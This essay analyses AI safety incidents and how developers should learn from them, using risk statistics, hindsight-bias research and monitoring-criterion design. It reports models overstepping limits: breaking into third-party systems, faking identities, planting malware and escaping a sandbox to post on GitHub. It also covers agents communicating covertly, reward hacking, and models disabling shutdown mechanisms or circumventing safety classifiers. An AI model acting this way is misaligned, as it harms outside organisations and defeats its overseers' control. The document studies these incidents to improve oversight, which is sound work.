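Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, and had an automated auditor run models through it from the beginning. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

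Anthropic gives several reasons not to read these as real-world rates. The auditor actively tries to draw out bad behaviour, so a fixed environment would probably produce less of it. Nobody knows how often ordinary use creates the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation. In every harmful run, the models treated at least part of the situation as fake, and any model that concluded it was in a simulation was right. Some of those runs may therefore show a model that correctly recognised the test and acted in a way it wouldn't on the real internet.

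The remaining results are another reason for caution. Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 22% of runs, fewer than either of the newest models, although it had caused what Anthropic called the most serious impact of the three July incidents. The test clearly separates Mythos 5 from the other models, but the exercise most resembled Mythos 5's own incident. The two-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could easily be due to chance. A developer could reasonably use such a test to check whether a particular failure has become rarer, but setting a threshold at, say, 30% would give the number a meaning that Anthropic does not claim for it.

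### No single root cause

Resampling can identify what triggers a behaviour, but explaining how the model acquired it requires looking at training. Anthropic looked at the training and found no single root cause.

Anthropic did find factors that probably contributed. One was its decision to train the final Mythos 5 without some early versions of deliberately impossible tasks, which reward the model only for accepting failure. It left them out partly because it suspected they made the model lazy and partly because employees found the version without them more usable. It now calls this decision a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the final Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8.

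Another possible cause is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that could teach this habit. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that version attacked in 38% of runs, while the company's ordinary models never attacked. This shows that reward hacking can lead to such behaviour, but not that it caused Anthropic's own incidents.

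Mythos 5 also has no obvious defect that would explain everything. Several older models, including Opus 4.7, scored worse for biased reasoning, but none came close to its 82% in the simulated exercise. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2 to 4% of training episodes for the models Anthropic checked, and did not become more common as training went on.

To write a criterion for a behaviour, a developer needs to know which conditions bring it on and what it looks like, but not its complete history. Anthropic's experiments show a fair amount about both. Removing the behaviour requires knowing how training produced it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to answer both kinds of question and to say whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes. Anthropic ran the experiments described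 here itself, but it has agreed to an initial eight-week investigation by METR.

### Looking back with the outcome in hand

Anthropic's September explanation carries a risk of hindsight bias, because the investigators knew how each run had ended. Baruch Fischhoff measured this bias in his 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. He gave people a short account of an unfamiliar historical event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four endings had been. One group didn't know the ending. Each of the other groups read that a different one of the four had happened. People who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57%. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still gave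 inflated probabilities.

Later studies have also found hindsight bias, with some limits. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants gave the actual outcome a probability of about 61% when told to judge in hindsight and about 50% when told to judge in foresight. Those who judged in hindsight first lowered their estimates from 59% to 49% when they were then told to judge in foresight, so deliberate effort may correct more of the bias than Fischhoff's results suggest. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning of them, but their memories of what they had expected still shifted towards what had happened.

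That shift in memory is a particular problem after an incident, when investigators ask staff what they had thought at the time. Notes that staff wrote before anyone knew the outcome are better evidence. Knowing the outcome also distorts judgments about whether a model ignored obvious signs, because a researcher who knows that the package reached the real PyPI will see proof of it throughout the transcript. Anthropic's test with separate copies of Mythos 5 is a partial safeguard, because each copy judged a single output without seeing how the run had ended.

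Investigators' methods also influence what they find. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) compared eight accident investigation manuals. All eight assumed that accidents come from chains of causes and conditions, and directed investigators mainly towards people, technology, organisation and information. The paper argued that the causes an investigation finds reflect its manual's assumptions, and that organisations then fix those causes. Because it studied manuals and not investigations, it is better evidence about where investigators look than about how often they go wrong.

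Anthropic's two explanations fit this pattern closely. In July it searched for runs that had reached the internet, read what the models had written, and found an open connection and a mistaken belief. In September it used methods designed to detect faulty reasoning and found it. The later explanation deserves more confidence, mainly because its tests could have contradicted it. If Mythos 5 had stopped when given stronger signs that the situation was real, the July explanation would have held up.

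An investigator who expects misalignment can also be wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers later found fairly innocent explanations. For example, some models disabled their shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The instructions had left it unclear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, and the models stopped disabling the mechanism once this was clarified. In another experiment, removing one sentence from the prompt cut a model's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. An investigator who wrote a criterion from first impressions of either case would have tested for a survival instinct, although the wording of the instructions explained much of the behaviour.

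### Containing the danger while the cause is uncertain

If a developer changes nothing until it is sure of the cause of an incident, other people's systems may remain at risk throughout the investigation. Anthropic published its revised explanation 48 days after starting its review, and METR acknowledges, according to The Decoder, that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

But a developer can contain a danger before understanding it. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it first saw transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and a day before it identified the incidents. In August, Anthropic reported that it had since moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation, paused some higher-risk training, and built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task, and alerts a person. These measures reduce the danger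 whether the models were honestly mistaken or recklessly biased.

A mistake in containment is also easier to undo than a mistake in a permanent criterion. If a pause proves unnecessary, the developer has lost some weeks of work and can resume, whereas a mistaken criterion may stay on the list for years and trigger alarms about the wrong thing.

Containment can still end too early, as it did when OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Anthropic restarted its internal evaluations before finishing its own investigation, though with several new layers of protection. A developer that does this needs to be able to say why the new protections would work even if its current explanation were wrong.

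Some permanent rules don't need to wait for the investigation either, because every plausible explanation supports them. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed and that the exercise is solvable in principle. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. But a rule about which patterns of reasoning should trigger an alarm depends on what Mythos 5 believed, and in July Anthropic would have written the wrong one. A developer that needs such a rule sooner can give it an expiry date, so that someone has to justify it again once the investigation is finished.

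## How far one incident should move a risk estimate

Once a developer can reasonably explain why an incident happened, it has to judge how likely another one is. That estimate affects how much it should spend on prevention and how many false alarms it should tolerate. A single incident is weak evidence about a rate, but a few short calculations show roughly how far it should move the estimate.

Calder, a hypothetical developer, puts its agents through 100,000 test runs a year. In two years it has had one serious incident, in which an agent broke into another company's computers. The obvious estimate of the incident rate is 1 in 200,000 runs.

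### The rates that fit one incident

If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a fixed number of runs follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is m, the chance of seeing exactly k incidents is m^k × e^(−m) / k!. Calder can use this formula to calculate an exact 95% interval for the expected number, which excludes any value that would make the observed count too unlikely.

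For one incident, the interval runs from 0.025 to 5.57 expected incidents in two years. If the expected number were 0.025, Calder would have had a 2.5% chance of seeing any, and if it were 5.57, a 2.5% chance of seeing one or none. Dividing both numbers by 200,000 runs gives a rate between about 1 in 7.9 million and 1 in 36,000. At the low end Calder would wait 79 years on average for its next incident, and at the high end it would have nearly three a year.

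If the two years had passed without an incident, the same method would have given Calder an interval from zero to 1 in 54,000. The incident raises the upper limit by only about half, but it also raises the lower limit above zero. It is therefore much better evidence against the claim that such incidents practically never happen than for the claim that they happen all the time.

More incidents would narrow the range slowly. At one incident every two years, Calder would need twenty years to record ten, and the top of the interval would still be nearly four times the bottom. A year without incidents is also weak evidence that a new safeguard works. At a true rate of 1 in 200,000, Calder has a 61% chance of getting through next year without an incident even if it changes nothing.

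### Adding what the developer already believed

Calder had some view of the rate before the incident, which statisticians call a prior, and it can combine that prior with the new data. For Poisson counts, it is convenient to write the prior as a gamma distribution, which has a shape and a rate parameter. The shape behaves like a number of incidents already seen, and the rate parameter behaves like the number of runs it took to see them. The distribution's average is the shape divided by the rate parameter. To update the prior, Calder adds the new incidents to the shape and the new runs to the rate parameter.

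Suppose Calder's best guess beforehand was 1 incident in a million runs. It could have held that guess weakly, as if it had seen half an incident in 500,000 runs, or firmly, as if it had seen five incidents in 5 million runs.

| | Weak prior | Firm prior |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.5 | 5 |
| Rate parameter (runs) | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Estimate before the incident | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
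| Estimate after one incident in 200,000 runs | 1 in 467,000 | 1 in 867,000 |
| Chance of at least one incident next year | 18% | 11% |
| Estimate if next year brings exactly one more | 1 in 320,000 | 1 in 757,000 |

With the weak prior, the incident roughly doubles the estimate, to 1.5 divided by 700,000. With the firm prior, the estimate rises by about 15%, to 6 divided by 5.2 million. Both results are weighted averages of the old guess and the raw figure of 1 in 200,000. The new runs make up 29% of the evidence in the first case and 4% in the second.

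Calder's calculation is only as good as the evidence for its prior. The firm prior would need something like 5 million comparable runs to justify it, and an AI developer seldom has that many, because most of its past runs involved models it no longer uses. One remedy is to discount the old runs. If Calder thinks runs of earlier models should count half as much, it can halve both settings of the firm prior, and the incident then moves its estimate to 1 in 771,000. Calder has to choose the size of the discount by judgment, because the statistics don't determine it. A developer that has just changed how it trains its models might reasonably count the old runs for almost nothing.

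### Doubting the threat model

The gamma calculation adjusts Calder's guess but not the threat model behind it, and the incident may mean that the threat model is wrong. Perhaps the model wrongly assumed that agents would stay inside their test environments.

Suppose that before the incident, Calder thought there was a 10% chance that its threat model was wrong and the true incident rate was 1 in 100,000 runs. At that rate, Calder should have expected two incidents in 200,000 runs, with a 27% chance of exactly one. Calder's updated estimate should depend on what the threat model had predicted.

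| | Model predicted 1 in a million | Model predicted 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents expected if the model is right | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Chance of exactly one if the model is right | 16% | 0.2% |
| Chance of exactly one if the model is wrong | 27% | 27% |
| Probability that the model is wrong, before | 10% | 10% |
| Probability that the model is wrong, after | 16% | 94% |

Calder calculates the last row using Bayes' rule. He multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the probability it gave to the actual result, then divides the product for "wrong" by the sum of the products. In the first column, the incident was only 1.65 times as likely if the model was wrong as if it was right, which isn't much reason to abandon the model. In the second, it was about 136 times as likely.

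So the same incident in the same number of runs can be a mild surprise or can nearly refute the developer's prediction, depending on what that prediction was. The more confident prediction even leads to the higher final estimate of risk. If Calder had predicted 1 incident in 100 million runs, its estimate, averaged over both possibilities, would rise from about 1 in 991,000 to about 1 in 107,000. If it had predicted 1 in a million, the estimate would rise only from 1 in 526,000 to 1 in 417,000.

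The result also depends on the starting figures. If Calder had started with only a 1% chance of being wrong, the incident would raise it to 58% in the second column and to less than 2% in the first. The alternative also has to be plausible. If Calder's rival theory had been a rate of 1 in 10,000, Calder should have expected twenty incidents under it, and seeing only one would be strong evidence against that theory. A frightened developer can easily go from "our model was wrong" to "these things must be happening constantly", even when its own records rule that out.

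Revising a risk estimate after an incident only works if someone wrote the prediction down in advance. Otherwise hindsight bias can make a threat model's failure look like bad luck. A prediction in words rather than numbers has a similar weakness, because a developer that called a danger "very unlikely" can decide afterwards whether that meant 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million.

### What to count

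Calder's figure of 1 in 200,000 is based on counting every test run as one opportunity for an incident. With real records, analysts have to decide how to count both incidents and opportunities.

Anthropic first searched 141,006 evaluation runs for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three incidents in six runs. Four of those runs were of the same exercise and attacked the same organisation, and Anthropic counted them as one incident. In August it found a fourth incident among transcripts that the search had left out, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious.

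The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives a very different figure from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models in late July, and in ten of those runs a model acted on its own against real targets on the internet.

| What is counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 affected runs | 141,006 hacking evaluations | 1 in 23,500 |
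| 3 incidents | 141,006 hacking evaluations | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 incidents | about 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |
| 10 affected runs | 122 runs of one challenge | 1 in 12 |

Each row applies to a different situation. The wide search roughly indicates how often anything this serious happens across most of Anthropic's testing and training, where models usually have no reason to attack anything. The institute's figure is closer to how often it happens when a model has a hacking task and an open internet connection, since Anthropic noted that the institute had given the models internet access on purpose. A developer about to run more hacking evaluations would therefore learn little from the third row. The fourth row would mislead a developer deciding whether to let customers use a model for office work.

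The later count of seven runs should not be divided by the original 141,006, because the seventh run was not among them. The original denominator is also somewhat uncertain, because Anthropic described those runs as ones in which Claude "could have obtained internet access". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took this to mean that the connection was open in all of them. If it was open in only some, the chance of an incident given an open connection was higher than 3 in 141,006, but nobody outside Anthropic can work out by how much.

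Runs that share a cause are a bigger problem, because the Poisson formula assumes that runs are independent. All of Anthropic's incidents took place in exercises built by one partner, whose environments were open to the internet by mistake. Dividing these incidents into more separate events makes the result look more precise.

| Events treated as independent | 95% interval for the rate in 141,006 runs |
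|---|---|
| 6 runs | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000 |
| 3 incidents | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| 1 shared mistake | 1 in 5.6 million to 1 in 25,000 |

The top row is too narrow, because four of its six runs repeated one exercise against one target. The bottom row discards some information, since the three incidents involved different scenarios and different models. It is better to split the rate in two and estimate how often an environment is open by mistake and how often a model does harm when it is. Anthropic has very little evidence for the first rate, only one mistake by one partner. For the second it has several incidents, plus the institute's ten runs. The split also shows what a repair would achieve, since sealing the partner's environments lowers the first rate but not the second.

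If Calder's 200,000 runs used 400 test environments 500 times each, and the incident came from a badly configured environment, then Calder has seen one faulty environment in 400. The interval for that rate runs from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 72. If Calder builds another 200 environments next year, almost three of them would be faulty at the upper end of that range. Calder could not have seen this from the figure of 1 in 200,000 runs.

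The choice of period can also distort the count. If Calder looked only at the six months in which the incident happened, it would have one incident in 50,000 runs, a rate four times as high. It should set the period by something unrelated to the incident, such as the date its present style of testing began.

### Incidents nobody noticed

The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents happened in April and came to light in late July. The fourth happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

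Late discoveries like these add to the number of incidents and weaken the evidence of safety from every earlier month that seemed clean. A month without a reported incident is evidence of safety only if somebody would probably have noticed one. If Calder thinks it detects half of its incidents, its 200,000 runs count as only 100,000 fully observed runs. Its estimate then doubles to 1 in 100,000, with an interval from about 1 in 3.9 million to 1 in 18,000.

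Mowshowitz made this objection to Anthropic's own reasoning. Much of the company's case for low risk rests on the claim that its models cannot do much harm in secret, so the absence of alarming evidence is reassuring. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic did not notice real break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. The models had done nothing to hide them. The lack of alarming evidence at Anthropic before July should therefore count for less than it seemed to at the time, though the break-ins do not refute the claim about secrecy, which concerns what models are able to conceal.

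The amount of monitoring is only a rough guide to how much to discount. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the incidents took place in a type of internal traffic of which Anthropic's automated monitor sampled just 0.2%. If the monitor samples individual actions at random, it has a 63% chance of sampling at least one action from a run of 500. But a single action may look harmless on its own, particularly in a hacking exercise. To learn its real detection rate, Calder would have to plant test incidents in its own records and see how many its staff and monitors find.

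### Near misses as extra data

A developer with one incident may have dozens of near misses. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) discussed how organisations learn from very few cases. An organisation can learn more from a single event by recording more details and letting people with different interests interpret it. It can also treat what happened as one of the ways events might have gone, and study the outcomes that almost happened. March and his co-authors warned that near misses can be read in opposite ways. When a pilot avoids a collision, it is evidence both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots are good at avoiding them.

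The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with this ambiguity by assigning each event a probability of reactor core damage. Such damage is too rare for the commission to estimate its frequency from accidents alone, so since 1979 it has run an Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Analysts take a real event, such as the failure of a backup pump, and feed it into a model of the plant. They calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong. The event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

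Calder could keep similar records. Suppose that in two years it logged twenty runs in which an agent found an open connection and left it alone. Calder judges that each had a 1% chance of turning into a serious incident. In ten more runs, including the one that did turn into an incident, an agent tried to get into an outside system. Calder puts the chance of serious harm at 10% for each of these, because its blocking software fails about that often. The expected number of incidents is 0.2 for the first twenty runs and 1 for the other ten, for a total of 1.2 in 200,000 runs, or about 1 in 167,000.

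This estimate is close to the figure Calder already had, but it is based on thirty events. The assumption that matters most is how often the blocking software fails. If it really fails 30% of the time, the total rises to 3.2 expected incidents, or 1 in 62,500, so testing that software properly may be the most useful thing Calder can do.

Nuclear analysts have to use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that a near miss would have become an accident. An AI developer can sometimes measure this probability by rerunning the AI model many times from the moment of the near miss. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack by itself in the original run but rarely did so promptly in reruns, so a developer shouldn't score a run by how it happened to end.

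AI developers have plenty of data for this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught the model getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (model responses). That could still mean up to a hundred events per million completions. Outsiders rarely get full counts. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained to Anthropic's chief executive that the company had not said how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container.

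The rate inferred from a near miss also depends on what counts as one opportunity for harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported on a near miss that lasted eleven months. The setting that switched off the filters had also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had, it found no evidence of concerning misuse. If each of the 133 million exchanges had been an independent opportunity for harm, finding no misuse would put the rate below about 1 in 36 million. But Anthropic argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take someone weeks of repeated use, so it makes more sense to count people. About 50,000 people had access, which raises the upper limit to about 1 in 14,000, even if the search would have caught all misuse.

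Near-miss counts can mislead. A developer that improves its monitoring will log more near misses even if its agents behave no worse, so a rising count may be good news. Analysts also score each event against their existing idea of how an accident unfolds, so they will give a low score, or none, to an early sign of an accident they haven't imagined.

### Anthropic's change of rating

In August 2026 Anthropic had to make this kind of judgement in public. Its Risk Reports rate the risk that a misaligned model with powerful access inside an organisation could cause a catastrophe. The rating was "very low" in February. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview kept that rating, though it put the risk higher than for earlier models. The report published on 14 August raised the rating to "low".

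Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.1 that the change reflected its "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in hacking evaluations. It added that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

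A company can stand by its reasoning and still raise its risk estimate without contradicting itself, much as in the second calculation for Calder. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's arguments imply a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, but there is a 5% chance that the arguments are badly flawed and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,700. If some surprising incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 15%, the overall risk more than doubles, to about 1 in 630, even though no step of the argument has changed.

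The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic divides the risk by type of misalignment. For each type, it multiplies the probability that it occurs, the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The recent incidents made Anthropic less confident in one supporting argument, that severe misalignment is unlikely in models not deliberately trained to have it. But Anthropic made the final change from "very low" to "low" by adding an allowance for uncertainty on top of this calculation, so a reader cannot trace the change to any particular factor.

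Mowshowitz agreed that uncertainty about the model was enough to justify "low", and was inclined to say "medium". Mowshowitz also gave a simpler reason for the change. Anthropic rated one component, the risk that someone deliberately engineers misalignment, as "low", and the overall risk can hardly be lower than one of its components. If that is right, "very low" would have been wrong regardless of what happened in July.

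The more serious criticism is that, as Mowshowitz observed, "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so nobody can tell whether the incidents moved the estimate by 20% or by a factor of ten, or how much they should have moved it. If Anthropic had written in February that it expected, for example, no more than one break-in of this kind in a million hacking evaluations, anyone could have worked out how badly the prediction had failed.

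Anthropic deserves some credit for raising its risk rating when it did. The report covers the period up to 15 July, and OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute all disclosed their incidents after that date, so Anthropic could have left them for the next report. It also had not yet read the transcripts of the institute's tests. But a temporary increase in a rating requires little of a company, so it may not achieve much by itself. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing its development broadly.

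### Acting before the numbers justify it

Some people would say that this arithmetic is irrelevant if the worst outcome is a catastrophe. They would want a developer to act on the first sign of trouble, because the catastrophe may happen before there are enough incidents to estimate a rate.

Calder's accounts show a limit to that argument, because its spending decision can depend on how much the incident moves the estimate. Suppose better isolation for its tests would cost $1.5 million a year and would prevent incidents like the one it had, each of which costs about $10 million. Before the incident, at 1 in a million, Calder expected 0.1 incidents a year and an annual loss of $1 million, so the isolation wasn't worth buying. Afterwards, the expected annual loss is about $2.1 million with the weak prior, which justifies the purchase, and about $1.2 million with the firm one, which doesn't.

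If there is also a 1 in 100 chance that such an incident turns into a disaster costing $1 billion, the average cost of an incident doubles to $20 million. Calder's expected loss was then $2 million a year even before the incident, so it should have bought the isolation at the start. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, the expected loss before the incident was $1.1 million a year, and the decision depends on the prior again. The answer therefore depends on how often an ordinary incident becomes a disaster, and Calder's one incident, which did not become one, is almost no help in estimating that.

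The case for acting early is therefore sound when the possible harm is large enough. It is stronger than these calculations imply if the harm would be irreversible, because a developer cannot learn from a disaster that ends its work. OpenAI reasoned roughly this way when it restricted work on Astra before tests had confirmed how dangerous the model was.

But this argument can justify almost any safeguard if the imagined loss is large enough. Safeguards compete for the same money and staff, and they also produce false alarms. A developer needs some reason to think that a particular disaster is a realistic extension of what it has seen. The best evidence it can get probably comes from rerunning near misses to score them.

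The argument also depends little on the incident that usually prompts it. If the stakes alone justify better isolation at Calder, they justified it a year earlier, and they may equally justify precautions against dangers that have not yet caused an incident. A developer that appeals to catastrophe only after an incident, and only about that kind of incident, will spend its money on preventing a repeat of the last one.

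## Choosing how general the new criterion should be

Once a developer decides to act on an incident, it has to choose whether the new criterion should cover only exact repeats, anything broadly similar, or something in between.

### Why one case cannot choose its own rule

Suppose investigators describe an incident by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent could reach the internet, whether its task was solvable and whether it was running at night. A simple criterion picks some of these features and raises an alarm whenever all of them have the values they had in the incident. Since each feature can be included or left out, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible criteria. Excluding the one with no features, which would flag every run, 1,048,575 criteria match the incident perfectly. The criterion that uses all 20 features flags only an exact repeat of the incident's values, while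 a criterion that uses one feature flags half of all possible combinations of values.

Other incidents narrow the choice quickly. If a second incident shares 12 of the first incident's 20 features, only 4,095 criteria match both. If a third shares seven of those 12, only 127 match all three.

Harmless cases help much less unless they closely resemble the incident. A harmless run that shares ten of the incident's features rules out only the 1,023 criteria that would have wrongly flagged it. But a harmless run that differs from the incident in only one feature rules out about half of all the candidate criteria, because every remaining criterion must include that feature.

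Resampling can produce such near-identical cases on purpose. In Anthropic's reruns of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, an explicit ban on access stopped the model, but evidence that the company was real did not. The criterion should therefore include authorisation and can omit whether the company is real. Knowing the mechanism helps a developer make this choice, provided that investigators listed the feature that mattered.

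Usually many criteria are still left after that, and the developer should lean towards the simpler ones. The reason is statistical.

### Why simple rules often predict better

*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) divides a method's prediction error into bias, variance and noise that no method can predict. Bias is the difference between the truth and the method's average answer across all the samples it might have seen. Variance is how much its answer changes from one sample to the next.

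If ten developers face the same danger and each writes a criterion around the details of the one incident it has seen, the ten criteria will differ widely (high variance), and most will miss the next incident. If all ten instead agree to review every run that lasts longer than a day, the variance is zero, but the rule is biased because it will always miss short incidents. Making a criterion more flexible usually reduces bias and increases variance, and with few cases, variance tends to be the bigger problem.

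Gigerenzer and Brighton demonstrated this by fitting curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More flexible curves fit the sampled days more closely, but a fairly simple curve was best at predicting days outside the sample. They then invented a place whose true temperature pattern they knew. A curve too simple to match that pattern predicted better than one that could match it but was far too flexible.

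The same thing happens when people combine several warning signs into one score. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared two ways of doing this. One used regression to fit a weight to each sign from past cases. The other put the signs on a common scale and weighted them equally. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for each method. The fitted weights were tested on people whose data had not been used to fit them.

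| Outcome | People | Signs | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 90 students | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 111 students | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Equal weights did better for both groups of students and clearly worse for the patients. According to Dawes, fitted weights start to do better at about 15 to 20 cases per sign. The data on grades had nine cases per sign, and the data on patients had 78. For the teachers' ratings, the regression used half of the students, or about 18 per sign, so either method might have done better.

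Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a larger comparison across 20 data sets. On average, counting the signs equally predicted better than regression. So did a rule called take-the-best, which goes through the signs from most to least reliable and decides on the first one that separates the two options. Regression was the most accurate on the data it was fitted to but the least accurate on new data.

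The advantage has limits. Equal weighting tends to do better when the outcome is hard to predict, when there are no more than about ten cases per sign, and when the signs overlap. Take-the-best did worse than a more thorough version of itself in an artificial test where the signs were unrelated.

A developer may have only one incident, while these studies had dozens or hundreds of cases and used signs chosen in advance. They are a good reason not to tune weights to an incident, but they don't show which signs to use. Dawes thought experts were good at choosing the signs. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the individual features they had recorded did.

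After an incident, investigators might choose four signs and give a run one point for each: no model has ever solved the task, the agent has a very large budget, it can reach a service that other agents use, and no monitor is running. They could then watch the highest-scoring runs most closely. This count is suited to ranking runs, the kind of choice Dawes had in mind, but investigators cannot use it to decide at what score to stop a run.

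Adding more signs after a miss may not make a model accurate, as Google Flu Trends shows. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues recount in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022) that Google combined 45 variables drawn from people's searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu. The model missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, and Google raised the number of variables to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version overestimated the share in 100 of 108 weeks. Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates from 2007 to 2015 with a rule that simply repeated the latest official figure. The rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, and Google's was 0.38. With the preliminary figures that a forecaster would have had at the time, the gap was smaller, but the rule was still more accurate, with an average error of 0.27 against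 Google's 0.42.

*Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* replies that people should not confuse simplicity with adaptability. One of the original paper's results supports this. A rule that repeated the figure from a year earlier was just as simple, but its average error was 0.73 and it missed the swine flu too. The winning rule did well largely because it got a new figure every week. An AI developer may wait months or years for its next incident, so a simple criterion that starts out wrong will not get such frequent corrections.

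### Five levels of response

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in a package store, the internal server from which they installed software. The developer could respond with a new criterion at any of five levels of generality.

| Level | Criterion | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact event | Agents leave messages in the package store | Count the entries in the store that read like messages |
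| The class of behaviour | Agents that should work separately exchange information by any route | Have a monitor read their reasoning and actions, and record the rate per thousand runs |
| The condition that produced it | An agent keeps going on a task with no permitted solution | Include some tasks known to be impossible and count how often agents stop |
| The assumption behind it | Separate runs cannot affect one another | Plant a marker in one run and have a model try to reach it from another |
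| Removal of the hazard | None needed, because each run gets its own read-only copy of the software | Check regularly that runs share nothing they can write to |

A criterion for the exact event takes little effort to apply, would raise few false alarms, and would catch agents using the same store in the same way again. But when agents rebuilt their message board in July, they stored messages in a different form than in the spring, so a check written around the first board could have missed the second. METR also found agents passing files to one another through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. These routes carried a small share of the traffic, but agents already had them if somebody closed the store.

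Watching for the whole class of behaviour would cover those routes and might have given a much earlier warning. OpenAI later found that severe cases of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to its research model. By then it had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this behaviour, so its spring monitors might have missed the rise. The monitor also needs information about which runs allow communication, because OpenAI trains some agents to work together and believes this training led to the unauthorised kind.

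The incident also belongs to more than one class. OpenAI named four patterns that contributed: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. A criterion that covered only communication would miss an agent that broke out alone. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a case in a model built to work by itself for very long periods. The model had instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub.

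A criterion for tasks with no permitted solution targets what triggered the agents' behavior. According to METR, an agent with an impossible task looks widely for ways to cheat. These tasks involved existing software, so agents often thought of downloading other versions of it, which led them to the package store and then to each other. The agent that started the main message board in July had already concluded that its task was impossible when it posted its first request for help. A monitor that flagged any agent for continuing after reaching this conclusion could have raised an alarm before that board existed. It would also catch agents that cheat alone.

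Other cases support this choice. In at least three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model faced a task it could not complete as set. But the criterion would have missed the model that posted to GitHub, because that model had completed its task and was following a second set of instructions that conflicted with the first. The criterion is also hard to apply, since nobody has a full list of impossible tasks. OpenAI found that agents using an unusually large amount of reasoning drove most of the incident. The amount of reasoning is much easier to measure than impossibility, though a threshold on it would also flag much legitimate hard work.

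*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) offers a method, borrowed from other safety-critical industries, for writing a criterion about the assumption behind an incident. The method is to describe a hazardous state, restate it as a constraint that the system must always satisfy, and add what should happen if the system violates it. Here the constraint would be that separate runs must not be able to affect one another, and staff would stop both runs if they did. Testing this constraint would reveal routes that no agent has used yet, but it would not catch an agent that does harm with access it is supposed to have. Passing the test would also show only that the constraint held against the attacks somebody tried. The agents got out of OpenAI's sandbox even though OpenAI had tested and validated it before the incident.

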